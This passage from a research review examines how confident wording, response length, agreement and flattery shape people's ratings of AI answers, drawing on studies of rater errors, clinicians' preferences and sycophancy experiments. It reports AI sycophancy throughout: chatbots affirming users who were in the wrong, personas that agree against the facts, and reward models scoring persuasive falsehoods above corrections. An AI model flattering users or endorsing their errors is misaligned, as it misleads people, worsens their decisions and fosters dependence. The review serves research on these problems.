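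Readers trusted the confident versions no more than the others, but they reported fewer flaws in them. Participants who reported a flaw in a flawed explanation rated their trust in the system at 2.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.1 for those who missed it and 3.2 for readers of sound explanations. Participants weren't randomly assigned to notice flaws, so the lower trust could also have come first and made them look harder.

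Warnings can lower trust too. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested messages about the risks of using AI for health information, rather than hedges within the answers. People who saw these messages rated AI as less competent and less honest, and were less willing to rely on it, follow its advice or share personal health information with it. None of the experiments in this section found that hedges or warnings raised trust.

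Lowering people's trust in an AI helps only if they mainly lose trust in its wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this with 210 people, using recordings of a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece and an AI tries to pick and place it. Participants who saw only the AI's original messages accepted 78 percent of wrong placements and couldn't tell them from right ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and a hedge wherever they knew the AI had picked the wrong piece, participants accepted 36 percent of wrong placements and still accepted 74 percent of right ones.

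A working system can't reliably identify its wrong answers in advance. Poelitz and colleagues placed the same hedges according to the model's uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance. Participants deferred to the hedges but didn't make better decisions. A rater who marks down every hedged response ignores useful information if the model hedges where it is likely to be wrong, but may lose little if it hedges more or less at random.

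### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied both confidence and length. They asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer to an exam or trivia question was correct. Each answer was worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and came with no explanation, a short one or a long one. Answers without an explanation had about 9 words, the short explanations 24 to 34, and the long ones 64 to 115, depending on the model.

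People's confidence rose with each step up in expressed certainty or length. The extra text didn't help them judge whether the answer was right. The probability that a person rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which would be 0.5 for guessing, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, too close to count as a difference.

In a related experiment, another 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations and scored about 0.6 on the same measure. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People also overestimated how often the models were right, partly because the researchers had chosen questions on which the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time. A participant who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain the effect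 of length, which comes from comparing different explanations of the same answers.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This result probably differs from the puzzle study's because these models' internal probabilities were much better at identifying errors. Better-matched wording still didn't help people answer the exam questions themselves. Most lacked the knowledge to improve on the model, and they accepted its answer 82 percent of the time.

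Trusting a response more because it is longer is risky when the extra length adds claims. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that the factual precision of model-written biographies fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 90.5 percent at about 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the longer biography has nearly nine times as many false claims as the shorter one and nearly five times as many true ones. In a second task, which involved describing facts at length, precision fell only from 98.1 to 96.9 percent.

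Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether length could compensate for planted errors. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited them by hand. The versions were about 50 or 100 words long, and some contained factual or language errors. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

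Wu and Aji converted people's choices between answers into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Among crowdworkers, long answers with several major errors rated 1,025 and short correct answers 970, so the wrong answer would be expected to beat the correct one about 58 percent of the time. Among twenty expert annotators, all with at least a master's degree, the same kinds of answer rated 892 and 1,029, so the correct answer would be expected to win about 69 percent of the time. The crowd's ratings were also bunched together, and crowdworkers and experts agreed barely more often than by chance, so carelessness may explain part of the result. Asking for separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language improved GPT-4's evaluations but did not significantly improve the crowd's. This supports Hosking and colleagues' conclusion that asking people about accuracy doesn't make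 them check it.

But experts respond to length too. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing lawyers compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to an excellent, good or intermediate standard. The document written to the higher standard was longer in 99.3 percent of pairs. To separate quality from length, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker document so that it was longer than the excellent one by as much as it had been shorter. If the originals had 1,000 and 700 words, for example, the weaker one was rewritten to about 1,300.

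Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 such pairs. They had originally preferred the excellent document 70.3 percent of the time, and now preferred it only 43.7 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part that goes with length, $L$, and a part that goes with everything else, $Q$:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving these gives 13.3 percentage points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$, so about two-thirds of the excellent document's advantage was associated with its length. If the documents were equally long, it should win 57 percent of the time. The estimate is rough, since the drop could plausibly be from 11 to 41 points. In the original pairs, a bigger difference in length didn't noticeably strengthen the preference.

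Yang and colleagues don't call this a length bias, because the longer versions may have contained useful analysis that the shorter ones lacked. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) kept the content closer to constant. A model rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, including length and jargon, then rewrote each new version to remove that feature, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

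Averaged across five features, exaggeration correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with those of four reward models (0.36). The average includes flattery, vagueness and list formatting, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. Still, it suggests that people don't much like padding or jargon for their own sake. They may prefer long or expert-sounding responses mostly when these appear to offer more content, which would fit the positive correlation between quality and complexity in Hosking and colleagues' study.

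### Which gap the experiments measure

Most of these experiments can show a judgment–truth gap at best, because they didn't ask the same people for both approval and judgment.

| Study | What people gave | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Quality scores and error marks, mostly from separate groups | Judgment–truth gap, wider for assertive text |
| Zhou and colleagues | Decisions to rely on an answer; preference votes | Judgment–truth gap in the game; neither gap in the votes |
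| Park and colleagues | Error reports, agreement and trust | Judgment–truth gap, probably wider for confident text |
| Poelitz and colleagues | Judgments of whether the AI was right | Judgment–truth gap, narrower with well-placed hedges |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Estimated probability that an answer was correct | Judgment–truth gap, with more misplaced confidence in long text |
| Wu and Aji | Overall choices and separate accuracy ratings | Signs of a judgment–truth gap among crowdworkers |
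| Yang and colleagues | Preferences between documents | Neither gap |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Preferences between rewritten responses | Neither gap |

Hosking and colleagues' results come closest to evidence on both gaps. Factual errors had little weight in the overall scores, which hints at an approval–judgment gap because one group's approval depended only a little on what the other group judged to be wrong. But when the tone became more assertive, approval rose and the crowd marked fewer errors. Both kinds of rating moved in the same direction, away from the researchers' checks, so comparing only approval and judgment would have missed most of the problem.

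## Experiments that vary agreement and flattery

Agreement is harder to vary than length or tone because it depends on what the reader already believes. "You were right to leave" agrees with one user and contradicts another. Researchers therefore need to know what each user believes, but preference datasets include this only when the user's message happens to reveal it.

### Agreement in preference data

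Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, argued early on that human ratings reward sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or matched the user's views more closely. They fitted a formula to predict people's choices from these labels. It predicted 71.3 percent of new choices correctly, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

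Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, but no single feature had a large effect. With everything else equal, a feature raised a response's chance of being preferred from 50 percent to about 56 percent at most. Truthfulness also raised that chance, so raters apparently rewarded both agreement and truth. These results don't show which they would favor when the two conflict.

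To find out, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, they generated a correction with an explanation and a persuasive response that endorsed the mistake. In the sun example, the false response was that filters on NASA's cameras make the sun look white. To make the falsehoods as convincing as possible, they sampled 4,096 versions of each false response and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers without internet access then chose between the correction and the falsehood.

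The crowdworkers usually preferred the truth, but less reliably on harder misconceptions, those that Claude 2 itself was more likely to treat as true. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the explained corrections above the falsehoods, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45 percent of the time.

None of these crowdworkers had stated the misconception they read about, so they had little reason to enjoy seeing a response confirm it. Their wrong choices more likely reflect a judgment–truth gap, with a well-written argument convincing some of them, much as assertive wording hid errors from Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. The experiment doesn't show how someone who held the misconception would have chosen.

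Agreement is also the right response when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI grader judge whether each user's claims in the preference data were valid and place each response on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In HH-RLHF, the winning response was more agreeable in 35.5 percent of cases and less agreeable in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points, and the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

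| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF may therefore come from cases where the user was right or at least had a reasonable argument. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model could still wrongly learn from these cases to associate high scores with agreement in general.

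The arena figures are more worrying. In the arena, the person who made the invalid claim also chooses the winner. This fits Findeis and colleagues' finding that arena voters, unlike MultiPref annotators, tended to favor agreement with a mistaken user. But two arena responses usually come from different models, which may differ in many ways besides agreeableness. Isolating the effect of agreement requires an experiment in which people discuss something that matters to them.

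### Telling people they were right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four situations adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had decided the person was in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken the person's side. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of the behavior. One of these experiments also varied the reply's tone, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI.

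In the third experiment, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with an affirming or a disapproving chatbot. The table gives the estimated effect of affirmation in each experiment, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participant's rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
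| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| I would come back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Affirmation raised every measure of approval, but it had a larger effect on what people believed about their own behavior. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received affirmation.

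Participants often described the affirming chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If they meant it, they would have ranked the responses in much the same order whether asked how fair each one was or how much they liked it, and the small gap between approval and judgment would have been misleadingly reassuring.

For the imagined conflicts, a verdict from Reddit provided an outside standard, though it reflects the norms of one online community. The real conflicts had no such verdict, and some of those participants may well have been right to be reluctant to apologize. The live chat shows that affirmation changes people's minds and raises their approval, but not how often it misleads them.

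None of the experiments included a neutral reply. When Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, people often took them as quiet approval. The higher ratings could therefore reflect pleasure at being affirmed, annoyance at being criticized, or both. In the live chat experiment, the affirming chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did, so the experiment compared roughly the current level of agreement with a much lower one. It did not test a chatbot that agreed more than current systems do.

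### Chatbots on both sides of the default

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested levels of agreement above and below a model's default. The study used system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model, to create three personas from GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" persona put accuracy ahead of agreement and held its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. A "soft-sycophantic" persona looked for merit in the user's view and raised concerns gently. A "hard-sycophantic" persona agreed even when the facts didn't support the user. The baseline was the same model without a persona.

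All four versions scored between 53 and 54 percent on ordinary exam questions. But when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to questions from a truthfulness test, the objective persona gave the right final answer 81.9 percent of the time, the baseline 59.6 percent, the soft-sycophantic persona 44.7 percent and the hard-sycophantic persona 8.7 percent.

Two hundred people then each talked with one of the four personas about three policy questions: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated the chatbot on five-point scales. The table shows how much lower the objective persona scored than each alternative, after statistical adjustment.

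| Objective persona compared with | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | −0.71 | −0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | −0.81 | −0.52 |

People also trusted the objective persona less than the baseline, by 0.52 points. They became less sure of themselves in 13.9 percent of discussions with it, compared with 3.6 percent for the baseline, 7.0 percent for the soft-sycophantic persona and 9.7 percent for the hard-sycophantic one. Some of the lower satisfaction may come from the discomfort of having one's opinion questioned.

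In a separate study, 198 people each wrote two complaint emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbors, and revised them with feedback from one of the four chatbots. An AI grader scored the drafts. The emails improved by similar amounts in every group, so the objective persona's greater independence had no visible benefit, though the task may have been too easy to show one.

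Naveed and Fain call the mismatch between reliability and ratings an "accuracy–approval gap", but they interpret it cautiously. They measured accuracy on test questions and approval in policy discussions, which had no correct answer, so no participant marked the objective persona down for resisting a falsehood. The prompts also changed tone and agreement together. Although the objective persona was told to remain respectful, people may have disliked the way it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

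In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested a chatbot made more sycophantic than the default, but not less. Their 1,510 participants each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, such as investing money, forecasting a company's earnings or deciding how much to send to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Depending on the task, they then decided alone, talked to a chatbot designed to resemble consumer products, or talked to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The extra instruction raised the share of the chatbot's points that supported the participant's leaning from 62 to 77 percent.

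People liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again. That last difference is statistically weak, but participants had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers carried out the choices of a randomly selected 1 percent of them. Changing the model had a considerably larger effect than making it more agreeable. People rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want it again.

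The lower usefulness ratings may have been accurate, because the more sycophantic chatbot gave people less help with their decisions. Talking to the default chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations and made them somewhat more accurate on tasks with a right answer. With the more sycophantic chatbot, decisions converged by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

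### Does approval level off?

One explanation for all these findings could be that approval falls when a chatbot agrees less than today's default but doesn't rise when it agrees more. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point" for validation.

Cheng and colleagues' live chat fits the lower half of this account, and the decision tasks fit the upper half. Only Naveed and Fain tested both halves on the same kind of conversation, and their results follow the predicted pattern. Differences calculated from their table put the hard-sycophantic persona 0.03 points above the baseline on respect and 0.12 points below it on satisfaction. But each persona had only about 50 participants, and the margins of error on the published differences are around a quarter of a point or more, so the study could easily have missed a modest preference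 for extra agreement.

The rating scale may also have hidden a preference for a more agreeable chatbot, because the baseline already averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for higher ratings. This objection applies less to the decision tasks, where people chose whether to meet the same chatbot again, and extra sycophancy brought no benefit there either.

The leveling off may depend on the topic. Someone deciding how much of a $3 endowment to give away may have little need for encouragement, while someone who has just described a fight with her sister may want much more. The live chat covered conflicts of this kind but had no chatbot that was more agreeable than commercial systems, so the leveling off remains untested on the topics where it seems least likely to occur.

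Some evidence conflicts with this account. In Prolific's votes, the more sycophantic of two responses had slightly better odds of winning, even after controlling for model strength. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6 percent of 500 people picked a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral one and a challenging one, although this result fits the account if the neutral chatbot was less agreeable than a typical product. By contrast, *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) reports that people's trust fell during a task when a model agreed with them against the facts. Approval may fall rather than level off when agreement produces errors that people can catch.

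"Today's default" also varies from model to model. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models and found that about three-quarters were less sycophantic than their default chatbot. If approval stops rising near that chatbot's level of sycophancy, developers of less sycophantic models might still get better ratings by making them more agreeable. They also found no upward trend in sycophancy among models released since 2024, as one would expect if developers had little to gain from increasing it, though developers may also have been trying to reduce it.

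The evidence for the lower half is fairly good. In both studies that tested it, people gave lower ratings to a chatbot that agreed less. The evidence for the upper half comes from one large study of mostly impersonal decisions and one small study of policy debates. Both halves are also stated as if agreement were a single variable, but the prompts in these experiments changed several things at once.

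### Agreement, flattery, warmth and respect

A chatbot can show agreement, flattery, warmth or respect without showing the others. Suppose a user plans to leave a steady job and open a bakery. "Yes, you should do it" agrees with her, "You have a rare gift for business" flatters her, and "It sounds as if this job has worn you out" shows warmth. Respect is harder to show in one sentence, but "Your rent estimate looks low to me; do you know something about the area that I don't?" disagrees while treating her as a capable adult.

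*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement from flattery by defining agreement as whether a model adopts the user's position, and praise as how favorably it evaluates the position or the person. For example, a model can call an essay brilliant without endorsing its thesis. Flattery is harder to distinguish from warmth. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Alignment Without Understanding* that research on human relationships separates the two by motive, since an empathetic person tries to understand while a flatterer wants something. AI systems have no such motives in the usual sense, so researchers must draw the distinction from the words alone.

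Measurements can mix the categories too. Naveed and Fain used ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy, and recorded "validation" in 50 percent of the objective persona's responses and 78 percent of the baseline's. But *FIGS* (2026) shows that acknowledging a user's feelings is enough to raise this score. The objective persona accepted the user's assumptions in 20 percent of responses, compared with the baseline's 50 percent, so it probably was less agreeable. It may also have been colder, and participants' ratings can't show which difference they minded.

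*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) tested the effects of agreement and personality separately. A thousand people spent a few minutes discussing a controversial topic, such as the value of space exploration, with a version of GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot a side and, independently, an extroverted or introverted manner. People found the chatbot more trustworthy, competent, persuasive and warm when it shared their opinion. Whether it shared their personality made little or no difference.

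The researchers assigned opinions separately from manner, so the higher ratings for warmth suggest that agreement alone made the chatbot seem warmer, apparently another halo effect. The objective persona's low score for respect is therefore weak evidence that it was rude, since disagreement may have felt disrespectful however politely it was expressed. But this experiment compared a chatbot that agreed with participants to one that disagreed, and a chatbot that presented both sides might have scored nearly as well as the one that agreed.

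Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone supports the same conclusion. They wrote the affirming and disapproving replies in both a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on how right people felt, how willing they were to repair the conflict or how highly they rated the response. This is discouraging for developers who hope to make disapproval more welcome through friendlier wording.

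Warmth does seem to matter in other settings. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people searching for information were more likely to go along with a chatbot's wrong answers when it was warm. People may rely on friendliness as a clue to reliability more when judging an unfamiliar fact than when reading about their own quarrel, where they can react to the verdict itself.

Results for flattery are more mixed. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two of the chatbots adopted the participant's opinion, and the other two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one chatbot offered praise and the other kept a neutral tone. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

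| | Adopted the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |
| Praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |

Chatbots that agreed with users seemed more authentic than balanced ones when the tone was neutral, but less authentic when the agreement came with praise. People trusted chatbots more when they seemed authentic. Praise also made chatbots feel more like a social presence, which was associated with higher trust too. A likely explanation for the pattern in the table is that people accept agreement or praise alone but become suspicious of both together.

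The result needs to be replicated, because its statistical support is modest and participants hardly noticed the difference in tone, rating the praising chatbots 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral ones 4.81. Cheng and colleagues found a weak sign of the same pattern, since affirmation raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was warm. If the pattern holds, removing compliments from a chatbot that still agrees too readily could make its agreement more convincing.

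*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire that divides sycophancy a little differently. Participants read a conversation between a chatbot and another person, then described the chatbot. Their answers fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement about the conversation. The table shows how each group correlated with other ratings in the two studies that used the final scale, which had 291 and 295 participants.

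| Correlation with | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.26, −0.34 | 0.24, 0.25 |
| Quality of information | −0.08, 0.00 | −0.27, −0.33 | 0.26, 0.26 |
| Intention to use | 0.01, 0.07 | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.29, 0.32 |
| Empathy | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.09, −0.06 | 0.45, 0.45 |

People who saw a chatbot as fawning also trusted it less and wanted less to do with it, while perceived enthusiasm went with approval. The direction of cause is uncertain, since someone who already distrusts a chatbot may read its politeness as fawning. The near-zero correlations for agreement are more surprising given the results of Eder and colleagues and of Cheng and colleagues. One difference is that these participants were reading someone else's conversation, so the chatbot's agreement did not support their own opinions or conduct. The contrast resembles the one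 between arena voters and MultiPref annotators, and suggests that outside raters may underestimate how much agreement appeals to the person receiving it.

Flattery also seems to influence what people do less than agreement does. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared the parts of their sycophancy measure, the share of supporting arguments best predicted how far people stuck with their original leaning, and flattery predicted it least. A chatbot may therefore do more harm by leaving out good objections than by being effusive.

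Respect has received the least direct study. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compares styles of chatbot feedback. One participant was surprised that the direct version was "so bossy", while most described the polite version as free of judgment and pressure. We can't tell from these comments whether politeness would have made up for the loss of agreement in Naveed and Fain's discussions. Researchers could test this by rewriting the objective persona's arguments in the baseline's tone and having people rate both versions. If satisfaction with the rewritten version stayed low, people would be objecting to the disagreement itself, but if it returned to the baseline's level, developers could make chatbots more independent without losing approval.

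## Ratings compared with verified answers

A rater who gives a wrong answer a high score may have missed the error, or noticed it and liked the answer anyway. Checking the answer against a reliable source reveals the error, but not whether the rater noticed it. To find out, researchers can ask her whether the answer is correct, or tell her about the error and see whether her rating changes.

*Search Arena* (2025) describes more than 12,000 votes on AI answers that draw on web searches. Three experts reviewed 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with users' votes 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Users weren't voting at random, but the review doesn't show whether the disagreements reflect users' mistakes, experts' mistakes or differences in taste.

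### Wrong answers to programming questions

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, with 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. They checked ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence against accepted human answers, documentation and other sources, and found that 52 percent contained errors. Current models do far better, so the study is now mainly useful for how people responded to the errors.

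Twelve programmers, all but one of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers on up to eight of the questions. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight incorrectly. Participants had 20 minutes and could run code and search the web, but could not use Stack Overflow. They scored both answers for correctness and other qualities, then chose the one they preferred.

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35 percent of the 56 comparisons, and 77 percent of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Five of ChatGPT's eight answers were wrong, so random choices among them would have been wrong about 63 percent of the time, assuming all eight questions came up equally often. With only about 20 such choices, the difference between 63 and 77 percent amounts to roughly three answers. The study therefore gives no sign that participants favored ChatGPT's correct answers over its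 wrong ones, but it is too small to show that they favored the wrong ones.

Participants also failed to identify wrong answers 39 percent of the time. Many probably believed the wrong answers they preferred. Ten of the twelve named correctness as a main reason for their preferences, and seven said ChatGPT's logical, readable explanations had made them believe its errors. On average, they rated the human answers more correct than ChatGPT's, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21, and preferred them more often.

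But Kabir and colleagues report the missed errors and the preferences separately. A programmer who spotted an error but still preferred the answer for its polite tone counts toward the 77 percent just as one who missed it does. The interviews can't fully settle which case was more common, because people are often wrong about what influenced their ratings, as Nisbett and Wilson's students were.

Participants probably missed some errors because they skipped checks. They often overlooked mistakes that they could have found only by running code or reading long documentation. Six participants blamed their lack of expertise, but familiarity with a topic was not significantly related to missing errors in it.

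### Clinicians' preferences and safety scores

A much larger study, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), analyzed data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians evaluate AI responses to medical questions. More than 700 clinicians recorded 26,804 preferences between responses from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote each one. They also scored responses from −2 to +2 on accuracy, harmlessness and other criteria. Negative scores meant that a response was misleading, unsafe or otherwise unacceptable.

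The same clinicians gave both the preferences and the safety scores, so the safety scores are expert judgments rather than verified answers. Clinicians also agreed with one another less about accuracy than about harmlessness, which is a reason not to treat one clinician's accuracy score as the truth.

For 5,168 comparisons, the data were complete enough to check whether a clinician's preference matched her own scores for the two responses. The table is derived from the rates that Elhassan and colleagues report.

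| The preferred response scored ... | Accuracy | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the other | 61.0% | 54.0% |
| The same | 36.9% | 42.0% |
| Lower than the other | 2.1% | 4.0% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety, emphasizing that the preferred response scored no higher than the other on accuracy in 39 percent of votes and on harmlessness in 46 percent. These figures can also be read more reassuringly, because most of those cases are ties. When the two scores differed, clinicians preferred the response they considered more accurate about 97 percent of the time and the one they considered more harmless about 93 percent.

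A tie might mean that both responses were safe or that both had equally serious problems, but either way the clinician had to choose on other grounds. In 19.8 percent of votes, the preferred response had no advantage on any safety-related criterion, so a reward model trained on those votes would learn nothing useful about safety.

In this study, what raters liked therefore differed little from what they judged appropriate, though they may have scored responses higher because they preferred them (a halo effect). Measuring how accurate their judgments were would require an independent check of the medical content.

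Comparisons between whole models look more alarming, but a model's failure rate depends heavily on the cases it received. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received negative harmlessness scores in 18.0 percent of ratings, compared with 7.2 percent for the second most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 6.8 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, which was near the bottom of the preference ranking. The models didn't all answer the same questions, and different specialties chose which models to evaluate. Clinicians gave negative accuracy scores to 86.9 percent of responses about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) but to only 0.3 percent of those in endocrinology.

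#### The part played by length

Clinicians tended to prefer the longer of two responses to the same question, but long responses received negative accuracy scores 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 24.1 percent for short ones. These failure rates compare responses to different questions, so they do not show that length led clinicians to choose worse responses. Difficult cases may lead models to write more and to make more mistakes. Responses to long case descriptions failed on accuracy 38.7 percent of the time, compared with 23.7 percent for short descriptions. The longer of two responses to the same question could therefore usually be the better one, even if long responses fail more often overall.

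Elhassan and colleagues also tested how well different features predicted preferences, using a measure on which 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. Predictions from the accuracy and harmlessness scores reached 0.551. Those from a "surface" group (length and the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness) reached 0.588, and those from all the features together reached 0.731.

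The surface group did slightly better on its own, but the two groups overlap heavily. Adding the surface features to the safety scores raises the measure by only 0.18. Calling completeness superficial is also odd in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign can be dangerous. Because the surface group combines length with clarity and completeness, its score doesn't show how much length alone mattered.

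### Revealing the truth before or after the rating

Because of the halo effect, asking raters for both a preference and a judgment can't fully separate what they believe from what they like. Researchers can avoid this problem by telling some raters the correct answer before they rate. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026) registered such an experiment, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, in May 2026. They planned to have 800 adults in the United States rate 30 AI answers each, for a total of 24,000 ratings.

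For each answer, the procedure has four steps:

1. The participant answers a multiple-choice question, with a bonus for accuracy. Depending on her group, the questions cover English usage and math, or political and social facts about American demographic groups that people often get wrong.
2. She sees an AI answer, which may agree or disagree with hers and may be right or wrong.
3. She states how likely the AI's answer is to be correct, with an incentive to report her real belief.
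4. She rates the AI's answer from 0 to 5 stars. Half the participants learn the correct answer before rating, and the other half learn it afterward.

The instructions ask the rater to score answers by what she would like from an AI assistant, and an incentive scheme encourages honest ratings. The AI's explanations come from ten prewritten templates that don't vary systematically with whether the answer is right or agrees with her. This matters because earlier experiments showed that a confident tone can hide errors.

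A random draw decides which answer the AI gives. If the participant is right, the AI agrees with her 75 percent of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option. If she is wrong, the probabilities depend on her group.

| When the participant is wrong, the AI ... | High-agreement group | Low-agreement group |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats her wrong answer | 45% | 25% |
| Gives the correct answer | 44% | 47% |
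| Gives a different wrong answer | 11% | 28% |

For a participant who gets half the questions right, the AI is correct about 60 percent of the time in either group. But agreement is a much better sign of correctness in the low-agreement group, where the AI would be right 75 percent of the time when it agrees with the participant and 47 percent when it disagrees, compared with about 63 and 55 percent in the high-agreement group. The participant would therefore have good reason to rate agreeing answers much higher in the low-agreement group, but only slight reason to do so in the high-agreement group.

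#### What the results could mean

The design produces four kinds of AI answer, because each can be correct or wrong and can agree or disagree with the participant. The table's ratings are invented to show what two simple explanations would predict.

| The AI's answer | Rated before the truth | Rated after the truth, if the bonus came from belief | Rated after the truth, if people like agreement itself |
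|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Correct, disagrees | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Wrong, agrees | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Wrong, disagrees | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

In this example, before participants learn the truth, they rate answers that agree with them 1.2 stars higher, whether or not those answers are correct. If this bonus disappears once they know the truth, they had rewarded agreement because they took it as a sign that the AI was right, and their high ratings of wrong answers would reflect a judgment–truth gap. If the whole bonus remains, they like agreement even when they know it is mistaken, which is an approval–judgment gap.

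The real result could fall between the two. If the bonus shrank from 1.2 stars to 0.4, belief would account for about two-thirds of it. The bonus could also turn negative if people resent an AI that confirmed their mistake.

Rewarding agreement before the truth is known can be reasonable. Someone who is 80 percent sure of her answer has good reason to trust an AI that gives the same one. She is misled only when she is wrong, and the researchers can use the beliefs she states in step 3 to check how much confidence the agreement gave her.

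Even if a bonus for agreement remained, it might not show that participants care much about agreement in general. A participant who gave the same wrong answer as the AI might forgive an error she also made, and one who gave a different answer may have been right and might resent being contradicted. For a cleaner comparison, researchers could use the study's data on questions the participant got wrong, and compare her ratings when the AI repeated her wrong answer with her ratings when it gave a different wrong one.

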